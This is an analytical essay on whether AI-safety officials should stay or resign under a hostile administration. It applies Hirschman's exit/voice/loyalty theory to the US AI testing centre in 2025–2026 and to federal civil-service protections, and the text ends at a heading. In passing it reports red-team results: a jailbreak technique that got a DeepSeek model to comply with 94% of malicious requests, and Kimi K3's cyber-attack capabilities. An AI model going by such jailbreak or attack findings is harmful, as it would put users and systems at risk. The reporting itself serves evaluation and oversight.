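# Whether safety-minded officials should stay or resign under an administration hostile to their aims

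## The choice between staying and resigning

When a new government takes office, some of the officials it inherits disagree with it about the purpose of their work. They can serve it, stay and object, or resign. Writers on public administration and political ethics have long argued over which course does the most good and which an official can honourably take. Officials who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now face this choice, as scientists, diplomats and government lawyers did before them.

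Suppose that a government employs a career official to test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Her post gives her access that few outsiders have. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the country's AI testing centre, reports that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements with them support testing in classified settings. An election then brings in superiors who regard such testing as a brake on industry and want her unit to promote the technology instead. She has at least seven options:

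- She can carry on, doing the new work as directed and keeping her opinion to herself.
- She can object inside, through her manager, a written dissent, the agency's lawyers or its inspector general.
- She can object in public while still in post, by speaking to the press or signing an open letter.
- She can refuse a particular order and wait for her superiors to respond.
- She can transfer to another office. NIST describes evaluators from across government taking part in its tests, so a move need not end her work on the subject.
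- She can resign quietly.
- She can resign with a statement of her reasons.

### What makes an administration hostile

A hostile administration here means a government whose declared policy opposes either the aims the state hired an official to serve or the aims she personally holds. The difference matters because an official whose unit is legally required to look for dangers can cite the legislature's instruction when her superiors' orders conflict with it, while an official whose aim is only her own has a policy view like any voter's.

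An administration may also be hostile to only some of an official's aims. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a turn towards the commercial potential of AI alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. NIST now says the renamed centre's mission includes guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An evaluator there could believe in some of her work but not all of it.

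What a safety evaluator may properly do depends a good deal on what her superiors ask of her. The most common case is a lawful policy she dislikes. For example, a new director might stop testing for one class of harm and reassign the staff to measure foreign competitors' models. As an unelected official, she would be putting her judgement in place of an elected government's if she blocked the change. She would also give officials with opposing views a precedent to use against the next government. On this view, she owes her superiors frank advice before the decision, and afterwards she should either do the work properly or resign.

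Suppressing evidence is different from setting priorities. Suppose the director tells the evaluator to take a finding out of a report, or to hold the report until the model is on sale. A government may decide what to do about a danger, and it has wide latitude over what it publishes. It has a much weaker claim to a report that records no danger when the test found one, because legislators and voters then judge the policy without the facts. The democratic argument therefore favours the evaluator here, although it favoured the director on priorities. In practice, the two kinds of case can be hard to tell apart. A director who never lets a test run prevents the evidence from existing, but to outsiders this looks just like an ordinary choice of priorities.

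An unlawful order might require an agency engineer to falsify a record, destroy documents the agency must legally keep, or pass one developer's confidential data to another. She has no duty to obey such an order, but more often her difficulty is recognizing that an order is unlawful. The agency's lawyers may have approved it, and an engineer is in a poor position to overrule them on a point of law.

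### Types of official

The same act can be routine for one official and close to a breach of duty for another. The differences run roughly as follows.

| Official | What the official owes | What the official risks |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Active support for the government's programme within the law, and candour in private | Removal at any time, for disagreement alone |
| Career official | Honest advice and competent service to governments of any party, and obedience to lawful instructions | Seniority, a secure income and a career; sometimes a sideways move to a post with no work in it |
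| Probationary or fixed-term staff | Much the same as a career official | Dismissal with little right of appeal, or a contract that the agency lets lapse |
| Outside adviser | Sound expertise, confidentiality and whatever the contract or agreement specifies | Access and future invitations, though usually not a livelihood |

Political appointees who dissent openly usually do so by resigning, because attacking the government's policy in public more or less means giving up the job. Career officials never promised to agree with the policy, so they can record an objection and go on working. The law has traditionally made it hard to dismiss them for this, although the new US job category Schedule Policy/Career removes most of that protection from policy-related posts. Probationary staff have the same duties as career officials but lack their job security. Outside advisers can speak most freely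 but usually know the least about what is happening inside the agency.

People in the same testing unit may work there under different arrangements. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which uses the centre's 2025 name, lists federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit bodies as ways to work with the centre. Even if two colleagues agree about everything, one may therefore have good reason to stay and the other to resign.

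### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about how firms, organisations and states recover after their performance starts to decline.

Exit means leaving. If enough customers leave a bakery because its bread is stale, the baker can tell from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. Voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting, from inside or outside it. It provides the reasons that exit leaves out, but it takes time, usually requires others to join in and may bring reprisals. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later article with the same main title as his book, Hirschman (1974) argued that he had understated the value of voice. He now thought it was most valuable where producers do not yet know how to do the job well, and he contrasted the detail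 of a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He had day care and psychiatry in mind, but AI testing also fits, since experts still disagree about how to measure a dangerous ability.

Exit can also weaken voice. When a state school declines, the first parents to take their children out are those who care most about teaching and can afford an alternative. They would also have led the complaints, so the school loses its critics but keeps its public funding. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, recalls Hirschman's hydraulic image, in which pressure released through exit leaves less steam for voice, and adds that school officials may welcome the quiet. In a testing unit, the people quickest to see that a test has become worthless are likely to have the best offers from industry. If they leave, the unit objects less, and a superior who wanted weaker testing loses nothing.

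Hirschman found some historical support for the idea that departures weaken opposition in J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy before the First World War. Areas with more emigration had a lower socialist vote and less labour militancy. MacDonald attributed this to land tenure and farm organisation, so emigration was not the whole explanation. Rulers can still use the effect deliberately. Hirschman interpreted Fidel Castro's tolerance of emigration from Cuba as a way to get rid of opponents without building an all-powerful secret police.

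Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes members slower to leave. A loyal member puts up with more in the hope that things will improve, and that hope gives her a motive to speak while she stays. Her threat to leave also carries weight, because everyone knows she would rather stay. But loyalty can just as easily keep her silent. Schoppa reports the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint that loyalty was an "ad hoc equation-filler", which Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome.

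Barry's second objection was that people make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, while Hirschman wrote as if they chose between exit and voice. This distinction helps sort the evaluator's options. Carrying on means staying and keeping silent. Objecting internally, objecting publicly and refusing an order all combine staying with voice. Resigning quietly is exit without voice, while resigning with a statement combines the two. A transfer is harder to classify, because she leaves the unit but stays in government.

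Scholars still dispute whether voice works without a believable threat to leave. In a formal model that William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published in 2017, a government gives way to a citizen only if she would lose less by leaving than the concession is worth to her, and the government would lose more from her departure than from the concession. Schoppa objects that the model takes for granted the hard part of politics, getting people to act together. He argues that people who cannot leave have more reason to organise, and that a shock that hurts many of them at once can move them from silence to joint protest. He concludes that voice works well when exit is easy or impossible, and badly when it is possible but difficult.

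Both arguments concern citizens, and neither fully applies to civil servants. The model's second condition is still relevant, because superiors who would be glad to see the evaluator go have no reason to concede anything when she threatens to resign. If Schoppa is right, she would do better to find out how many of her colleagues feel as she does and cannot easily leave either.

The theory has a more general limit under a hostile administration. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, a retrospective on the book at fifty, observes that Hirschman assumed governments and firms would listen. He was writing about organisations whose performance had slipped and might improve if they knew. A hostile administration has changed direction on purpose, and the evaluator's superiors see what she calls decline as success. Neither her complaints nor her resignation will change their aims. Exit and voice then have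 to work through somebody else, such as a legislature, a court, the press or the next government.

### Leaving a producer of public evils

An official who leaves an AI testing unit still has to live with the models it no longer tests properly, unlike a shopper who avoids stale bread by changing bakeries. Hirschman's book draws this distinction using the economic concept of a public good, which reaches everyone whether or not they paid for it, and its opposite, a public evil, such as a disastrous war or polluted air. Nobody can fully exit from the producer of a public evil, because a member who leaves stops contributing to the harm but remains exposed to it.

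Unlike a shopper choosing between loaves, the official has to compare what the unit will do if she stays with what it will do if she goes. If her going makes its work worse, she shares in the damage, so it can be rational to stay in an organisation she has come to despise. This reason for staying disappears if she has no influence and the unit's reports would read the same without her. The reasoning is also easy to abuse. Hirschman, who had watched officials stay on through the Vietnam War, saw that the argument for staying to prevent the worst can seem stronger as an organisation's conduct gets worse.

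Since she cannot escape the results, she also has a reason to keep fighting after she leaves. In the 1974 article Hirschman expected people to choose voice over exit more often when a public interest is at stake. Customers drift away from a food that loses its taste, but some will campaign against one that endangers health. He pointed to the large US universities, which had usually sold their shares in companies whose management they disliked, but began to keep them and press for change when the complaint was about pollution or racial discrimination. *The Ethical Investor* (1971), a book from the debate at Yale, recommended selling only after other attempts to correct the company had failed, and warned of "illusions about moral purity" among those who sold at once. The parallel with officials is imperfect because a company cannot dismiss a shareholder for complaining.

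After the US invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970, Hirschman saw people take up protest as something fulfilling in itself. He described taking part in a movement for a policy as the next best thing to having the policy. This helps explain why people speak out even when doing so may hurt them. It also gives officials a reason to be cautious about their own feelings, because objecting can satisfy them even when it changes nothing.

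### The case for staying and the case for leaving

Hirschman's framework describes how leaving and speaking up affect an organisation, but it does not settle what a person ought to do. In *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, Levine treats the choice as an ethical one, tied to the question of what makes a good life. He thinks resigning can be a matter of conscience, and that staying and speaking up is right in some important situations.

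The first argument for staying is that an official in post can block, delay or soften dangerous decisions. An evaluator can correct a careless threshold, argue for one more test or warn a superior who has misread a result, and whoever replaces her may not bother. She also knows why the unit built a test in a certain way, what went wrong last time and whom to ring at each developer. Hirschman noted that firms which have spent time and money training a specialised supplier must spend that time and money again if they switch, and a testing unit that loses an experienced evaluator is in much the same position. Staying also has option value, because a new minister, an election or a serious accident can change the government's mind. After an accident, a sceptical superior may want answers quickly, and a unit that has lost its experts cannot give them. Defenders of a permanent civil service would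 add that if officials left whenever they disliked an election result, each government would end up with a staff of its own supporters.

The first reason to leave is complicity, the moral responsibility a person bears for contributing to a wrong that others direct. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* lists ending complicity among the things that exit achieves. The evaluator's skill improves the unit's output and her reputation makes it more believable, whatever she privately thinks of it. If she does a real wrong to prevent a greater one, she still has dirty hands. Her superiors may also marginalise her, keeping her on staff but out of meetings while citing her team as proof that the government takes safety seriously. She could spend years this way when she might have done useful work elsewhere. Finally, people seldom give up a good post over a trifle, so her resignation signals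 to legislators and journalists, who cannot see inside the unit, that something there may deserve their attention. Hirschman thought in the 1970s that exit from the US government had fallen into "excessive disuse". Once she has left, she can explain herself without asking a press office first, although classification rules and her duties of confidence to developers still bind her.

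## What happened to US government AI testers in 2025 and 2026

The staff of the US AI testing centre have faced something close to the imagined evaluator's choice. The Commerce Department set up the centre inside NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. Companies voluntarily agreed to let its staff test their models, often before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed the results. The centre therefore depended heavily on the goodwill of whoever was in office.

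### Losing the word "safety"

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. That month the administration left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A week later Axios reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissal of probationary employees. Most of the staff were on probation because the institute was new. Axios could not tell whether the administration chose them because of their work or because they were the easiest people to fire.

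By May the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Officials were then planning to keep "safety" in the unit's new name, and an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same duties as before. But the name they announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped the word.

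In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the duties listed below his remarks kept the core of the centre's old job. The centre would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for abilities that might threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On paper, testers who already worked on those subjects lost little, but those who studied risks that are harder to demonstrate, such as people losing control of an advanced system, had more reason to worry.

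Those who stayed got a good deal done in the following year. In September 2025 NIST released CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In November CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. The following spring CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported.

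The staff's less visible work, as listed by NIST, includes guidance on the statistics of model testing and an agreement to support the evaluation of AI tools that federal agencies buy. An interagency taskforce on national-security testing, which the institute launched under Biden, was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

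The centre's emphasis had changed, however. At a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: adoption of AI across the US economy, conditions abroad that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Before the renaming, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint pre-release tests of American models. Afterwards, the named models in its published evaluations were mostly, and perhaps entirely, Chinese. Public reporting on American models had therefore declined well before anyone ordered a halt.

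### The turn back towards testing

In spring 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, held back the general release of a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at breaking into computer systems, and gave access to only about 40 organisations. The administration had treated safety testing as something that slowed industry down, but it now urgently needed people who could assess such a model.

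Commerce also picked a director for the centre, Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was out within days, four according to several reports, and there are two accounts of why. In the press account, which MeriTalk relays from the Washington Post, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in open dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk.

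Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In both this account and the Post's, Commerce chose Burns and then quickly dropped him. The department gave no reason, so its version neither contradicts nor confirms the Post's explanation, which implies that Burns lost the job because of experience that would have helped him do it.

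The government still wanted models tested after this episode. On 5 May Commerce announced agreements for the centre to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after their public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Commerce had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. The staff who remained made a practical difference here, because the government could extend an existing programme instead of starting one. Later in May, however, Commerce removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

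On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under the arrangement, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

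The order gave the most sensitive part of the work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide which models counted as "covered". The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, doubted that CISA was able to help, since the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the AI testing centre already did.

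### What the centre stopped publishing

A week after the order, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause would last while agencies implemented the order, and testing inside government would continue. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The White House did not confirm the instruction, and a spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

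Two members of Congress then wrote letters about the halt. Both letters relied on press reports, so neither is independent proof of what the White House ordered. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the first on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He took the reports to mean that the centre had to stop publishing its findings from frontier models altogether, and he asked the administration to let it publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and pointed in particular to the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and copied in Lutnick, whose department houses the centre.

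Ro Khanna, a Democrat and the senior minority member of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He said the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer reported on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed it to study both and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". He also asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the centre's documents on testing agreements and the reported blocking of its assessment reports.

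The centre's publications fit Khanna's version better than a total stop. The centre finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released the assessment on 17 July (CAISI 2026). Its key findings cover the model's abilities, safeguards and security, but not party narratives, which had been a main finding about DeepSeek ten months earlier. The centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August, the day before Khanna wrote.

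So the June instruction either left room for reports on Chinese models or allowed exceptions. Budd had singled out those reports as valuable, and the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks after his letter, but there is no evidence that he changed anyone's mind. By November even these reports seemed to have stopped. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

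### What a closed centre could not have done

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The testers gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. It never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

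The testers also had the model attack a simulated company network, an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but in one attempt out of ten it completed the whole attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate the model's ability somewhat.

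Officials could not have produced such a comparison from scratch in a week. The testers needed results from earlier models, access to American models with their safeguards turned off, and knowledge of how to run the tests. If Commerce had closed the centre in 2025, it would have had to recruit new people and negotiate that access again before it could contribute. What the government would have lost is less certain. The British institute is much larger, and since the two bodies published jointly, outsiders cannot tell how much the American staff added. The GLM-5.2 assessment is better evidence of their contribution because the centre produced it alone. The centre found that a freely downloadable Chinese model had roughly matched the overall ability of an American model released six months earlier.

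Useful results did not bring the centre much influence. During the summer the administration blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the centre was only peripherally involved. It seems to have tested one of the blocked models days before the model went offline, and Fall, who had become director in April, received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The technical reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre.

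### The move towards the White House

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. Commerce gave no reason for his departure. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes an official saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in April Commerce had introduced him as "the next Director" and did not call the appointment interim. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

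By October the unit had its third name in sixteen months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission on NIST's CAISSI page is almost word for word the one Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". An official who judged her position by the written mission would have seen little change.

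On 12 October CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. That invitation would explain how White House officials could tell a Commerce unit what to publish in June. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions.

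On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would politicise the work and that someone might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget was small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of a two-year government loan.

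Later in November, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Hindustan Times reported in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. An official who had moved from Commerce to work under Cairncross would have had a new superior within weeks.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises of wide-ranging investigations and a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety. From January, the centre's staff may therefore have committees that want to hear from them, although one bill before Congress would make the NSA responsible for compulsory model reviews.

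The administration was relying more on companies to check themselves. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?") reported on a follow-up meeting at the White House in December. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee was to meet by the end of January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, had already asked the Associated Press what was left for government testers to do under such a system.

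### Two readings of the record

People who think the staff were right to stay can point to the timing. In February 2025 the administration was preparing to dismiss many of them, and in May 2026 it was signing new testing agreements on their behalf. Their superiors came to believe that testing mattered because of a powerful new model, not because the officials had persuaded them. Staying had option value because the centre still had people who knew how to test that model.

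Later events fit this account poorly. The June order gave the classified testing to three other agencies, and the advisers who decided what happened to Anthropic's models seem to have paid little attention to the centre's tests. If the government had come to value the centre's expertise, one would expect it to have given the centre the classified work, or at least to have consulted it closely about Mythos and Fable. A renewed interest in testing also doesn't explain why the centre lost two directors between April and July. The administration wanted model testing, but it may not have cared much who did it.

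A harsher view is that the staff now make the work look like safety testing, even though the White House supervises it and outsiders cannot check it. The publication pause, the new reporting line and the missing findings on Chinese propaganda all fit this view. Developers can also tell the public that the government has tested their models, while the public cannot learn what the tests found.

The administration has made little effort to use the centre as cover. It removed "safety" from the name and took down the web page that advertised the new testing agreements, which a government that mainly wanted to reassure the public would surely have kept up. The July assessments are also evidence against the idea that the centre is cover, because they contain specific results and methods that other experts can examine. There can be honest reasons for secrecy about cyber abilities, and an elected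 government is entitled to move a testing unit closer to its decision-makers. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that officials might tamper with findings, but the AP reported no case of this.

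## Finding out how secure a government post is

Most of the AI testing centre's staff were easy to dismiss in February 2025 because they were new. A colleague doing similar work in a permanent post elsewhere in NIST could have much stronger rights. Before an official decides whether to stay under a hostile administration, she needs to know who can remove her, on what grounds, and who would hear her appeal.

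An official can learn most of what she needs to know about the security of her post from three documents. Her agency issues a Standard Form 50 each time it hires, promotes or reclassifies her, and the form records what kind of appointment she holds. Her position description has a number she can check against published lists. The advertisement for her job may mention conditions she has forgotten.

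### The main classes of post

| Type of post | Grounds for removal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary or trial period, usually the first year | Almost any lawful reason, including the agency's needs | Very limited, apart from discrimination and whistleblower complaints |
| Fixed term, after the trial period | Misconduct or poor performance during the term; no reason needed to let it lapse | Against dismissal, but not against the lapse |
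| Permanent career post in the competitive service | Misconduct, poor performance or abolition of the post | To an outside board, then a federal court |
| Schedule Policy/Career | Any reason the law does not forbid | None outside the agency |
| Senior Executive Service | Misconduct or poor performance | Full appeal over misconduct, an informal hearing over performance |
| Political appointee | None needed | None |

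A new AI evaluator may have to complete a trial period before she gets even the limited protection of a fixed-term employee. CAISI's advertisement for evaluators, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, offers an appointment that NIST can extend up to four years without a new competition. NIST may also require a one-year trial period. She loses her job at the end of that year unless she receives written certification that keeping her "advances the public interest". NIST may consider its own needs and goals as well as her performance, so a manager can let her go without finding fault with her work. Before 2025, a probationary employee stayed by default unless the agency acted to remove her.

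Most permanent career officials are in the competitive service, which hires through open competition. A manager who wants to dismiss one for misconduct must normally give her 30 days' written notice with reasons, consider her reply and issue a written decision. A separate procedure for poor performance gives her a chance to improve first. She can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such disputes, and then to a federal appeals court. Private disagreement with government policy is not a ground for dismissal.

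The Senior Executive Service consists mostly of career managers who work just below the political appointees. Agencies can move them more easily than they can dismiss them. An agency can reassign a senior executive with 15 days' notice, or 60 if the new job is in another area. A new agency head must wait 120 days before moving senior executives against their will. Career executives who are removed for poor performance generally have a right to a lower-ranking post. The roughly 4,000 political appointees have no such protection.

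### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Trump created Schedule F by executive order in October 2020. This job category removed most protection against dismissal for career officials with influence over policy. Joe Biden cancelled it soon after taking office, before agencies had put it into effect, and his administration added further safeguards in an April 2024 rule. Trump revived the category on the first day of his second term, and it became Schedule Policy/Career.

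The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, completed the new rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), in February. It took effect on 9 March and undid the 2024 safeguards. A post can be moved if it has a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. Agency heads propose posts, and the president decides which ones to move. OPM expected about 50,000 posts to be moved, or roughly 2% of the federal workforce.

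Trump moved far fewer employees, 8,000, when he signed the order implementing the rule on 3 June. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* quotes an official saying that 97% of the posts were at GS-15, the top ordinary civil service grade, or above. The administration had no plans to add more. The posts include chief information officers, regulation writers, programme managers and lawyers who help set agency policy.

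The appendix to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists the posts in the schedule by agency. For NIST it lists four position descriptions, all for policy advisers of various ranks and none for AI evaluators. Several people can share one description, so the appendix doesn't show how many NIST officials lost protection. An evaluator whose description number isn't in the appendix stays outside the schedule unless the president adds her post later or she moves into a listed one.

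Officials in listed posts should already know, because Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, told agencies to notify them within seven days and issue each one a Standard Form 50 dated 3 June. These officials lost the notice and reply procedures and the right to appeal to the board. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates retaliation complaints from most federal staff, but the employing agency now handles those from this group. According to Defense One (2026), whistleblower complaints go to the agency's general counsel.

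The order also affects what an official receives when she leaves. She can qualify for severance pay if her agency dismisses her, unless its written notice gives poor performance or misconduct as the reason. If she resigns in protest, she gets no severance.

McKenzie (2026) reported in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* that three lawsuits against the category, all filed in early 2025, were still under way in June 2026. A coalition of unions and an environmental employees' group had updated its challenge in March to cover the final rule. Protect Democracy, a campaign group with a separate case, planned to amend its complaint after the June order. Some Democrats in Congress have sponsored a bill to restore the protections. Their party will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill.

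### Accountability to elected leaders

The administration's main argument is that an election has less effect if officials obstruct the president's lawful instructions and nobody can readily remove them. Voters elect him to carry out a programme, and he relies on officials to turn it into rules and budgets. In the order, the administration also complains of poor management, noting that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove one for seriously poor performance.

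OPM also argues that a merit-based civil service worked for decades without a general right of appeal. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive hiring but left presidents free to dismiss officials for most reasons. A 1912 law required agencies to give employees written reasons and a chance to respond, but the agency still made the final decision. Veterans gained the right to appeal outside their agency in the 1940s, and Congress set up the present system in 1978. In *Leonard v. Douglas* (1963), a federal appeals court let an agency remove a policy official because his superiors did not think he was the right person to advance their policies.

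That case supports the administration's position on officials who actually make policy. A president who wants to relax AI regulation has a reasonable claim to an adviser who will help him do it. The claim is weaker for an official who measures what an AI model can do, because the result should be the same whichever policy the president prefers.

The Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce* argues that the administration has misdiagnosed the performance problem. The Partnership, a non-profit group that studies the civil service, wants better management tools and clearer standards for leaders as well as staff. Its argument has some force because supervisors also struggle to remove people from non-policy posts. If slow procedures are the problem, the government could speed them up for everyone and keep an outside appeal. Schedule Policy/Career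 is better suited to strengthening presidential control, which OPM openly gives as an aim.

OPM forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination in these posts. Scott Kupor, its director, says that officials' politics do not matter and that whistleblower protections remain. Critics reply that an official must now rely on the agency that wants to remove her to enforce those protections. Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, predicts that workers who once reported waste and mismanagement will be afraid to speak. That seems plausible, although he said it just after the order came out. Of the public comments on OPM's proposal, 94% opposed it, but people who comment on proposed rules are not a representative sample of the public.

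### Dismissing people in groups

Job protections designed for individual cases help less when an agency dismisses whole groups of people. The administration dismissed more than 25,000 probationary employees in 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. In September of that year, Judge William Alsup ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had unlawfully directed agencies to carry out the dismissals. But he did not order the agencies to rehire everyone, partly because many people had moved on and partly because he expected the Supreme Court to overturn such an order. A court may therefore rule that an official's dismissal was unlawful without giving her job back.

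Permanent staff can be laid off through a reduction in force, in which an agency abolishes posts. The agency ranks competing employees by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. The Commerce Department's 2025 layoff handbook covers both term and career employees, including those on NIST's separate pay system. A long-serving evaluator would usually rank above a newcomer, but seniority helps little if the agency abolishes every post in her group.

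In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with its general plans for layoffs while litigation continued, but courts have still blocked particular cuts. During that year's 43-day government shutdown, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including Commerce, received layoff notices. A judge stopped the layoffs, and agencies reinstated those who had already lost their jobs. Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'* describes a September 2026 settlement in which the administration withdrew its policy of shutdown layoffs. An agency that wants to revive them must give the unions 30 days' notice.

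Congress can also protect a particular organisation. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled against a plan to halve the staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). After Hurricane Katrina, Congress had given FEMA control over its own staffing. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026) quotes her remark that the 50% figure looked "pulled from thin air". In November a federal appeals court stopped officials from firing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. As Pillard (2026) explained in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Congress had given a separate board the final say over his removal.

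The AI testing centre has no comparable statute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* notes that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make it a permanent unit within NIST. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but making its staff harder to dismiss would require further provisions like those at Voice of America.

### Whether anyone will hear an appeal

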